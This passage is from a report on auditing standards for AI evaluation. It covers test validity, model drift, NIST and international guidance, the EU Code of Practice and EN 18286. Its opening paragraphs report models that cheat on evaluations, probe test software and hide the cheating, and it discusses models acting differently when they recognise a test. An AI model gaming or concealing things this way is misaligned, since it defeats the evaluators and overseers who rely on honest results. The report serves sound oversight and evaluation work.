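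Averaging over more runs can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like and realistic settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always misbehaves in test-like settings and never in realistic ones, and the other misbehaves half the time in both. If an evaluation mixes the two settings equally and reports only the average, both models score 50%. The laboratory has to report results for each setting separately, and it needs realistic versions of its tasks. When nobody can build a convincing version, Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the effect on the claim as undetermined.

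Models also sometimes break the rules of a test, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports this in every model examined for it. The models didn't reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore reviews records of the runs by hand before it publishes capability results.

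An undetected shortcut makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, this could cause a harmless model to fail. In a test of competence, such as one a hospital uses to choose a model, it could let an inadequate model pass. A standard for either kind of test therefore needs to require a review of the runs.

### Models that change after the test

Even a sound result describes only the version the laboratory tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a fairness audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests to models from five providers. Each model read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, then chose whether to fund the startup and how much to offer. The profiles differed only in the founder's gender, origin and university. A year after the September 2025 audit, two of the four models it covered had been retired and one was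 no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen to about four fifths of its original size.

The retired models' successors also favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts and in one case through a different part of the decision. A claim that such models favour elite universities would have stayed true for the year, but a claim about the size of the effect would not. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, so no notice period covered the 12 months for which a bias audit counts under New York City's hiring law.

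Larger changes can occur sooner. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

An outsider can't easily tell whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that it was serving the same model it had evaluated for safety. A provider can also alter safety filters, hidden instructions or connected tools without changing the model itself. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict or may discourage benchmarking, which makes independent retesting harder.

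Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information. An auditor with a contract might get access to a provider's internal records, and a standard could require that access. If a certificate holds only as long as the model doesn't change, nobody outside the company can check that condition without that access.

### Which claims survive?

These gaps do not affect every claim equally. For the repaired web-server test, a committee could choose any of the following stated properties:

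| Stated property | What it needs besides accurate test records |
|---|---|
| The model broke into this server at least once | It didn't take a shortcut |
| This version, with these tools and 50 million tokens per task, solved none of these 299 tasks | Nothing more |
| Under those conditions, it solves less than 1% of the tasks on the list, with 95% confidence | The laboratory drew the tasks independently and at random |
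| An attacker with the same resources would succeed against less than 1% of real servers | The list resembles real servers, the testers tried at least as hard as the attacker would, and the model behaves in use as it does in tests |
| The model cannot break into web servers | No tool, prompt or method that anyone could use would work |

The second property is only that this effort, under these conditions, did not produce the behaviour. That would be true even if the model recognised the test and held back, so it is not very informative. Barnett and Thiergart think nothing should be inferred about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests unless the assumptions are justified. Salaudeen and colleagues are more optimistic about imperfect tests, if people draw narrower claims from them.

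A committee can support a standard for discovering dangerous abilities with much less reasoning than a standard for certifying their absence, because one genuine success proves that the model can do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. Vishwarupe and colleagues likewise find that when a model behaves differently outside tests, claims about what it did under observed conditions still hold, but claims about how often it does something in real use become weaker.

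### Dates and triggers

The record of a test never expires, but the claim that it describes the model in use does. A committee can build the limit into the stated property:

> On 1 March 2027, version X of the model, with the listed tools and up to 50 million tokens per task, solved none of 299 tasks drawn at random from the list. With 95% confidence, it solves less than 1% of the list under these conditions. This result applies to the model in use until 1 September 2027, or until a listed event occurs.

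The events should include more than a new version number. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, based on capabilities, drift in behaviour and changes to components. In this example, the triggers might be someone getting the model to solve a listed task, a routine check giving a different result, or the provider adding a tool.

Only some changes to an AI system require a full retest. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses a register to record the exact configuration behind each piece of evidence, its date, a review date and the events that would invalidate it. The response to a change depends on its size and how much the evidence relies on the altered component. For example, the owner might just record a reworded greeting, but ask a person to review a new data source and repeat the test if the model gains the ability to run code.

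It also matters who must show that a result still holds after a change. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, treats a change as invalidating earlier approval until the applicant shows otherwise. An AI standard with the same rule would require the provider to show that a new safety filter doesn't affect the evaluation result. Without that rule, an outsider would have to discover the filter before they could question the result.

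A laboratory can watch for unannounced changes with a small monthly check, for example by testing the model on 20 new tasks and treating any success as an alarm. One check has an 88% chance of catching a rise in the model's success rate to 10% (1 − 0.9^20), but only a 33% chance of catching a rise to 2%. False alarms are also common. A model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% has a 45% chance of setting off at least one of six monthly checks (1 − 0.995^120). A success should therefore lead to a full retest rather than immediate loss of the certificate.

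The expiry date also needs a justification. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask developers why their safety argument should hold for as long as they say, and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For a fixed version of a model, how long the argument holds depends mainly on how quickly attackers' tools and methods improve. If the claim covers later models, the period also depends on how quickly capabilities grow.

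AISI has estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models can do doubles every 4.7 months, measured with 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate, it grows 2.4-fold in six months (2^(6/4.7)). If a committee considered ten-hour tasks dangerous, a six-month certificate could cover a developer's later models only if the tested model's limit was about four hours or less. This margin assumes that growth won't speed up, a forecast that Barnett and Thiergart say nobody has the track record to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a provider for timing its evaluations by a "safety buffer" without explaining what the buffer is.

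### Should standards wait until the gaps close?

Some researchers think a common standard would be useful now, partly because evaluations are so inconsistent. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* proposes expressing each measurement as the amount of some concept in a population of instances. Two laboratories that both claim to measure hacking ability might then learn that one counts flaws the model finds and the other counts flaws it exploits. With both measurements in the same form, readers can question and compare them, even if neither shows that a model is safe.

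Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They think developers should probably run evaluations even when the assumptions can't be justified, because the results are still informative. They object to using such results to argue that a system is safe.

However, comparability is harder to achieve than it looks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, when AISI tested models released over the past year with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the estimated trend in cybersecurity ability was about 60% steeper. Laboratories that all used the smaller budget would have agreed with one another but underestimated how fast models were improving.

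That is a reason to specify the conditions in any claim of comparability, but not to delay every standard. AISI revealed the underestimate by varying the budget and reporting the results at each level, and a standard could require everyone to do the same. A committee could publish such a standard now if it stated only that conforming results are comparable under the listed conditions, and named the assumptions that nobody has yet justified. A buyer could then compare two models at 50 million tokens per task and see that nobody has tested either at 500 million.

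## What do current documents on evaluating general-purpose AI promise, and do they say why?

Evaluators of general-purpose AI have guidance, but little of it is a finished technical standard. NIST has drafted guidance on running benchmarks and outlined a standard for AI testing. An international network of government institutes has published advice for outside evaluators, and researchers have proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. The EU has a code of practice that model providers can sign. These documents differ considerably in how much they promise.

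### Guidance that promises little

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. Evaluators following the draft begin by defining clear objectives and choosing benchmarks that meet them. In NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI describes the contents as "preliminary best practices" for voluntary use. The practices draw on CAISI's work evaluating frontier models with US organisations and on research into measurement.

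The draft is meant to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations. CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and it asked commenters which practices are established and which are emerging. An auditor needs the same information, because a practice that laboratories have only begun to try can't have much of a track record.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on that draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, published the guidance in July 2026. It is meant to help third-party evaluators run tests that somebody else designed, and covers deciding what to measure, choosing a benchmark, adjusting prompts and settings, running the test and finding bugs.

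The guidance doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also excludes attempts to get round a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that use tools, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The imaginary test of whether a model can break into computer networks would fall mostly outside its scope because the model needs tools, although the guidance notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

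The network doesn't promise that evaluators who follow its advice will get the right answer or catch every dangerous capability. It does hope that shared ways of understanding AI will build trust and support "confident adoption", but a customer would be wrong to take this as a guarantee that a tested model is safe.

NIST has since started work on another excluded topic, uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November, open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI.

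NIST's plans for a formal testing standard are modest for a different reason. According to the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the field is developing too quickly for a specific or technical standard, so the standard can only offer "a framework and toolkit". It would define terms such as validity and reliability and help organisations turn their objectives into requirements. Most testing methods would appear in an appendix, if at all.

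In the outline, NIST expects that formal verification of large models will usually be infeasible, that results will be valid only for a limited time, and that some objectives cannot be made precise enough to test. It considers certain characteristics of systems based on large language models "likely impossible to ascertain with complete certainty".

The outline defines validation as checking that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so the evaluator has to know the use, its context and the organisation's needs. Nobody could validate a general-purpose model in this sense, because no single use determines what it has to do.

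An organisation that followed the finished standard would have a sensible procedure for choosing tests, but the tests could still be poor. NIST plans to base the new standard's structure partly on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. If certifiers ever issued certificates for the new standard, customers might again wrongly read them as describing an organisation's products rather than the organisation.

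A published standard is still some way off. When NIST updated its project page in July 2026, the testing document was only an outline. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST is working on the actual wording. NIST will then submit the draft to the US committee that deals with SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Even if it did so at the start of 2027, the usual three years would put publication around 2030, though NIST hopes a thorough draft will shorten the process. NIST intends its framework to fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance on AI testing and with future standards. Once SC 42 takes over, NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor, so the frank passages might not make it into the published standard.

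### Disclosing a test and doing it well

A reporting standard specifies what evaluators must disclose about a test, while a testing standard specifies how to run it. Disclosure is easier to audit because much of the evidence is in the report.

STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish about their models, starting with tests for chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed it in 2025. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They aim to help developers present results clearly and to help outsiders tell whether a report has enough detail to judge how rigorous the tests were. A report that fully describes a poor test therefore meets these aims.

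If testers in the network example gave the model no tools, a good reporting standard would require them to disclose this, and readers could discount the low score. A testing standard that allowed the same evaluation would have failed, because it was supposed to ensure a trustworthy estimate.

Reporting standards can have false passes too. A laboratory might write "suitable tools" in the space for tools, from which readers learn almost nothing, or list tools that the model never had. An auditor could expose the vague entry by asking another laboratory to repeat the test from the report alone, but would need the original laboratory's records to expose the false one.

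NIST is also preparing a standard for public documentation of AI models and datasets, which is further along than the testing standard. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) reports that the initial draft of July 2026 contains practical templates. NIST says the draft lists information that "should or could" appear. If that wording remains, a company could leave out something important without breaking a requirement.

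Such standards could improve current practice in many ways. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored 12 well-known papers on how fully they disclosed the benchmark, the testing software, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the eight papers about AI agents averaged 0.38 and the four about static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models, and none fully specified a copy of the software environment that others could use. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so another reader might give somewhat different scores. Ghaderi does not claim that a well-documented result is trustworthy.

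The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for more than disclosure. Signing is voluntary, but providers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. As the network points out, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is correct under the test conditions and isn't caused by something like a fault in the scoring program.

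These are properties of the result, and a provider could try to achieve them in many ways. Someone still has to decide how much validity is enough. A strict regulator might reject every study that Uuk and colleagues rated, because none had high external validity, while a lenient one might accept any study that discussed the problem.

### What an auditor could check

The network uses "should" for nearly all its advice. Some of the advice is weaker, such as that evaluators "consider" practical factors like cost, and an auditor would struggle to show that someone hadn't. The network uses "must" in one place, where it says that evaluators testing typical performance "must ensure" that the result reflects how the model would perform in practice. This is among the hardest things in the document to check, because it amounts to proving external validity.

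Other advice is much easier to audit. The network advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of how any AI judge marked them. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and the settings. The network explains that summary scores are not enough on their own and that logs may be impossible to interpret later without these details. An auditor can ask for these records and recalculate the score from them.

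A correct calculation doesn't mean that the model solved the tasks honestly, so the network also advises evaluators to read the records for shortcuts, misunderstood instructions and refusals. An auditor could slip in a few records of known cheating and see whether the reviewers notice. But the advice doesn't specify how long evaluators should keep the records. It also doesn't specify who may see them, so a laboratory could follow it without showing them to anyone.

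Preregistration, a useful safeguard, appears only in the glossary, where the network defines it as agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data and calls it best practice for AI evaluations. In the main text, the network tells evaluators to decide in advance what they are evaluating for and to record the settings they tried and discarded, but it doesn't ask them to register the whole plan. If a laboratory keeps changing the tasks until a model passes, the record will show this only if the laboratory keeps it honestly.

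| Document | What it aims to secure | Reasons or basis | Force | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | More valid, transparent and reproducible benchmark evaluations | CAISI's experience and measurement research | Voluntary advice | Whether evaluators follow each practice, and how well established it is |
| The network's guidance | Support for outside evaluators who run existing tests | Short reasons for many provisions, but not for some of the numbers | Voluntary advice | Logs, settings, separation of data, reported uncertainty |
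| NIST's testing outline | A framework for choosing suitable tests | A long account of why AI is hard to test | None yet | Whether the concepts are clear and consistent |
| STREAM | Enough detail for outsiders to judge a test | Expert consultation and worked examples | Voluntary proposal | Whether the report contains the details |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Evaluations that are valid and reproducible | General principles in its recitals | Voluntary to sign, then a commitment | The provider's evidence of validity, once somebody sets a threshold |

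### How much of the test to hold back

The network gives no reason for some of the numbers in its advice on dividing up test questions. It recommends three non-overlapping sets: two to five questions for trying things out by hand, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the other 20–30% for the final score.

Evaluators should keep the final questions separate because a prompt chosen for doing well on certain questions will tend to score too high on them. The network calls scoring a prompt on the
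 questions used to choose it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It doesn't explain the percentages, but a footnote calls them a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of exploratory or tuning questions usually matters more.

An auditor can calculate how much a large tuning set helps the evaluator find the best prompt. For example, a benchmark with 100 questions might use four for exploration, 71 for tuning and 25 for the final score. If one prompt gets 60% of questions right and another gets 50%, and their results are independent, the evaluator will prefer the worse prompt about 11% of the time with 71 tuning questions and about 26% of the time with 20.

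The price is a much rougher final score. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 50% on 25 final questions has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. If the evaluator tuned on 20 questions and kept 76 for the final test, the margin would be about 11 points. The split between tuning and final questions also affects a claim that a model lacks an ability. If the model gets every final question wrong, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 11.3% with 25 questions but 3.9% with 76.

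Which division is better depends on the purpose. An evaluator who expects the choice of prompt to make a large difference needs more tuning questions, while one who wants to show that a success rate is low needs more final questions. A margin of error of five percentage points requires 385 final questions, so under the suggested percentages the benchmark would need roughly 1,300 to 1,900 questions in total. Few benchmarks on specialised dangers are likely to be that large.

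The network also recommends power analysis where possible, which means calculating how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a small benchmark, that number may be more than 30% of the questions. A better rule would have the evaluator calculate how many final questions are needed to support the claim, then use the rest for tuning. If too few remained for tuning, the evaluator would need a larger benchmark or a weaker claim.

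This doesn't make the advice bad, because the network offers the percentages only as a starting point. But a committee that copied them into a standard and changed "should" to "shall" would need a reason, and the network hasn't given one.

### Checking for a degraded model

In the same guidance, the network advises evaluators to check whether their results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published results, and to investigate substantial discrepancies. The network explains that providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state, for example because they have compressed it too much or misconfigured the software that formats conversations, and that average scores may not make this obvious.

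The property is that the result describes the intended model, not a damaged version of it. The reasoning is sound within its limits, since a damaged model will often score lower than the published figure. But the exploratory set has only about two to five questions.

Suppose the developer reports a score of 80% and the degraded version would get 60%. An evaluator who asks five questions and requires at least four correct answers will pass the degraded model 34% of the time and fail the undegraded one 26% of the time. The check can catch a model that answers nothing correctly, but it is nearly useless for detecting smaller losses.

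The 71 tuning questions would work much better. If the evaluator requires at least 50 correct answers, a healthy model passes about 98% of the time and the degraded one about 5%. This adds little work because evaluators run those questions anyway. An auditor can find both the weakness and the repair because the network explained what the check is for. If it had only told evaluators to start with five questions, an auditor would have had no basis for judging that five is too few.

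The check also assumes that the published score is right and that the developer used similar settings. If evaluators investigate only discrepancies, their scores may drift towards the developer's, because they will miss any mistake that happens to produce the expected score. That would undermine a main reason for having a third party test the model. The network advises evaluators to document the problems they find and any mitigations. An auditor could use those records to see whether corrections mostly moved scores closer to the developer's.

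### What is "appropriate" access?

Undefined words matter especially when the provider decides how much evaluators can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. The paper considers what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive and how much time they have, and it proposes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can send requests and read the answers but learn little else about the model. At the middle level, they also get partial access to its inner workings and substantial information about it. At the highest, they get full access and comprehensive information.

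Two providers could both describe the access they give evaluators as appropriate and still get very different results on the repaired web-server test, which a model passes by failing all 299 tasks. Suppose one provider leaves its safety filter on during the test and the other provides the same model without the filter. If the model succeeds at 5% of tasks on its own and the filter stops nine out of ten of those successes, its success rate with the filter is 0.5%. The model then passes the test 22% of the time with the filter (0.995^299) and almost never without it.

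The appropriate level of access depends on what the result is supposed to show. If the claim is about the product as customers use it, the test should include the filter, and the 0.5% result is below the 1% limit. If the claim covers attackers who can get round the filter or steal the model, evaluators need to be able to switch the filter off.

There is a reasonable case for a flexible word, because different risks call for different kinds of access, deeper access can create security problems, and a fixed rule might go out of date as evaluation methods change. The Code could keep this flexibility and still require each provider to record the access it gave evaluators and explain why that was enough for its claim. For a claim about misuse, the provider could compare the evaluators' access with that of the strongest attacker it has in mind. It would also have to justify the time it allowed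 them.

Complete access to a model doesn't guarantee a good test. Evaluators could still give it 25 questions, none of which resembles the danger they are worried about. Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful.

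## Who checks standards today, and against what?

Most of the documents now guiding AI evaluation are advice that no public authority has approved. The European Union does officially review one class of standards, called harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Reviewers check whether meeting the standard ensures compliance with that law. This is close to what an audit of a standard has to check, except that the audit would ask whether meeting the standard secures the properties the standard itself states.

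### From request to legal effect

The European Commission explained the procedure, and its own part in it, in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. For AI, it works like this:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards covering particular articles of the AI Act. It first did so in 2023 and issued an amended request in 2025.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. Each draft includes an annex that maps its clauses to the legal provisions they are meant to cover.
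3. Interested parties can comment on the draft through their national standards bodies, which then vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the law and its request.
5. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who meets the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat them as meeting the legal requirements it covers.
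6. If the European Parliament or a member state later thinks the standard does not entirely satisfy those requirements, it can make a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

These steps may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one that governs them (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

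The Commission's checks matter more because of a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction*, an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed stone laid under a Dublin building whose floors later cracked. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once it has been cited in the Official Journal, even though a private organisation wrote it, so the Court could interpret the standard for the stone. It pointed to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the drafting and its check of the final text.

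The judges who confirmed the legal status of harmonised standards also held that a construction product's presumed fitness for use didn't bind a national court deciding whether the product was good enough under an ordinary contract of sale. The presumption therefore didn't settle the quality of the stone in that case.

### How the Commission assesses AI standards

The Commission gave its account because Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained that the drafting of AI standards was secretive and dominated by large companies. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Ombudsman sent the Commission detailed questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025).

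The Commission pays outside consultants to assess standards for many laws, but for the AI Act it relies on its own staff, mainly in its AI Office, with help from its research centre. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The Commission argues that attending the meetings lets them spot problems early. When it relied on consultants, such problems commonly led to rejections or further revisions.

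The staff use the consultants' checklist, which CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed on. Its criteria include these:

- The requirements should be coherent with EU law, without interpreting it or unsuitably repeating it.
- The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and appropriate, so that people can demonstrate compliance with the law in an objectively verifiable way.
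- Requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, has a 2023 version called *Common checklist for ESOs*. It includes boxes for "fulfilled" and "not fulfilled", with room for comments.

A reviewer who applied these criteria strictly would have caught some of the faults in the forensic DNA standard, such as the term "sufficient" studies, which leaves plenty of room for arbitrary choices. The flaw in the invented web-server standard would be harder to catch, because its 20 tasks and 15 attempts at each are clear and another laboratory could reproduce the procedure. The reviewer would find the flaw only by asking whether the test was "appropriate" and then doing the arithmetic. None of the criteria the Commission describes requires evidence that people who followed the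 standard got better results than people who didn't.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against the checklist. The main problems were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission says the exercise confirmed that it has the expertise for the final reviews. The exercise showed that the officials can find problems, but not how many they miss. The Commission could estimate that by planting a few known faults in a draft before reviewers see it.

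The Commission has also examined a standard's purpose, not just its wording. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and have different overall objectives, which a comparison of headings alone might not have shown.

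The Commission checks that a standard was properly developed and that its content aligns with the law. If both conditions hold, the Commission considers that it has no power to interfere with the technical content. For a test, it is hard to separate technical content from alignment with the law. Suppose a law required "appropriate" accuracy and a committee chose a 20-task test to demonstrate it. The number of tasks looks like technical content, but if 20 tasks are too few to reveal poor accuracy, the standard doesn't align with the law. Depending on how cautious they were, an official could accept the number or reject the standard because of it.

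The reviewers' independence is also limited. They don't draft or vote, but officials from the unit that advises the committee also review its work, so they may be judging text that reflects their own advice. Knight also wanted reviewers involved from the beginning, but they were to be independent experts named in the standard.

The Commission also has reasons to want the standards finished. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists late standards in its recitals as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than expected. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A reviewer with no responsibility for the timetable would find it easier to reject a draft, though none of this shows that the officials were lenient with any of them.

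If a finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can refuse to cite it and consider writing its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to write any, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

### EN 18286 and its mapping annex

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the procedure for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

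EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. It isn't a test of general-purpose models. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model could use the standard to organise its work on the tool, but conforming to the standard would not show what the model can do.

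The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the European Commission's 2025 request concerns high-risk systems and doesn't ask for any. Providers of general-purpose models therefore can't get a presumption of conformity from the standards now being written under that request. They can use the EU Code of Practice to show compliance instead.

The introduction to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft of EN 18286 dated October 2025, equates quality with meeting every obligation that the Act places on providers. The draft thus defines quality as legal compliance, although it also includes explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

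CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the published standard, makes broader claims. It says the standard contributes, along with others, to "trustworthy, secure, and responsible AI across Europe", and mentions that failed or biased systems can ruin lives. A customer who read only the announcement could easily expect EN 18286 to prevent such failures.

The draft's mapping is in Annex ZA, which is formally informative although the foreword calls it an integral part of the document. The main provision is Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system and lists what it must include. Even the clause headings show how closely the draft follows that list:

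| Article 17 requires | Clause in the draft | What matching them leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for testing and validation | 8.4, Verification and validation | Whether the tests would reveal a harmful system |
| Monitoring after the system is on the market | 9.4, Post-market monitoring | Whether the provider would notice harm, and how soon |
| Procedures for reporting serious incidents | 9.5, Reporting serious incidents | Whether staff would recognise an incident |

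An auditor can use a mapping to find gaps in a standard without examining any company, for example if Article 17 required something that no clause matched. Companies can use it to see which legal requirements the standard is meant to cover and what they still have to show by other means. When the law changes, the mapping helps the committee find the entries that need to be checked again. The EU amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, four days before CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286.

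But a mapping can't show that the clauses achieve anything. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool follows its written validation procedure and keeps every record. The procedure calls for testing the tool on 50 suitable candidates from each of two groups. The tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable candidates in one group and 20% in the other. With samples this small, the usual statistical test would miss the difference about 70% of the time. The entry linking the validation clause to Article 17 would be the same whether the provider tested 50 candidates from each group or 5,000.

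EN 18286 arguably isn't supposed to set sample sizes. It is a management standard, which has to suit companies of every size, and other standards are due to cover subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. An auditor therefore shouldn't fault EN 18286 alone for a weak test, and would have to find out whether any standard in the set requires a better one.

For a buyer who wants a hiring tool that treats people fairly, the argument for relying on EN 18286 has two steps:

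1. An organisation that meets EN 18286 complies with Article 17.
2. An organisation that complies with Article 17 will probably provide a fair tool.

The Commission assesses whether a standard agrees with the text of the AI Act. The further claim that a tool meeting the Act's requirements will be fair is a prediction about the law's effects. Parliament and the member states presumably believed something like it when they passed the Act, but nobody has to test it at any stage of the procedure, so a standard's agreement with the Act is not evidence that a tool meeting the standard is fair.

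The two steps would become one if the law itself required the property. For example, if the law capped the difference in error rates between groups at two percentage points, a standard that ensured compliance would also ensure that much fairness. Reviewers would then have to check whether the required tests could detect a larger difference. Article 17 instead mostly requires written policies and procedures, so a standard can match it closely without establishing how good the product is.

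EN 18286 also doesn't fit well with the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should concern products rather than a company's competence or resources. The draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission cited the published standard anyway, which makes sense because the law requires an organisational system. The checklist's criteria suit standards for products better than standards for organisations, so the Commission can't apply them mechanically.

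### When a review found clauses insufficient

The Commission does sometimes find that meeting a clause is not enough. In January 2025 it cited EN 18031, a three-part standard for the cybersecurity of radio equipment, which includes phones, smart watches and connected toys. The citation came with restrictions, set out in Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138:

- In all three parts, clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2 deal with passwords but allow the user not to set one. A product that lets its user do this gets no presumption of conformity from the standard.
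- In the second part, clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6 deal with access control. For some toys and childcare equipment, a manufacturer could follow them without giving parents or guardians control over access. The presumption doesn't apply in that case.
- In the third part, which covers equipment that handles money, clause 6.3.2.4 sets out ways of securing software updates, such as digital signatures and access controls. The Commission decided that none of them was enough on its own to protect financial assets, so this clause doesn't support the presumption.

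A device without a password is a false pass because it could meet the requirements while leaving its owner exposed to the attacks that the law was meant to prevent. The Commission's reviewers discovered this by reading the text and considering what a conforming product could look like, rather than only matching headings. An auditor would do much the same when designing the weakest case that complies.

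They also had an easier job than reviewers of AI tests will have. The risks of leaving an internet-connected device without a password are well known, so they didn't need an experiment. Reviewers can't tell from reading a clause on AI validation whether a conforming test would catch a model that behaves differently when it recognises the test. Somebody would have to run the test on a model known to have that fault.

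EN 18031 is also one of the few harmonised standards that publish reasons, in sections headed "rationale" and "guidance". The Commission specified that these sections give no presumption of conformity, which addresses one worry about publishing reasons, that explanatory text might acquire unintended legal force.

A restriction changes a standard's legal effect but not its text. A manufacturer whose product falls under a restriction can't rely on the standard alone and must have an approved outside body assess the product. But the product may still conform to EN 18031 as written. A buyer who sees only "conforms to EN 18031" could miss the restriction, especially outside the EU, where the Official Journal has no legal force.

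### What the Ombudsman decided

The European Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how. The Ombudsman announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

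The decision is good evidence that the Commission's review is more than a formality, because the Ombudsman's team inspected documents as well as reading the Commission's reply. It isn't evidence that EN 18286 improves AI systems, because an ombudsman judges whether an institution has behaved properly, and the Commission could behave properly and still approve a standard that has no effect.

The dispute over openness affects anyone who wants to audit a standard. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Outsiders can therefore ask the Commission for a standard it has cited. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, experts' contributions or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC,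 whose members sell standards. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

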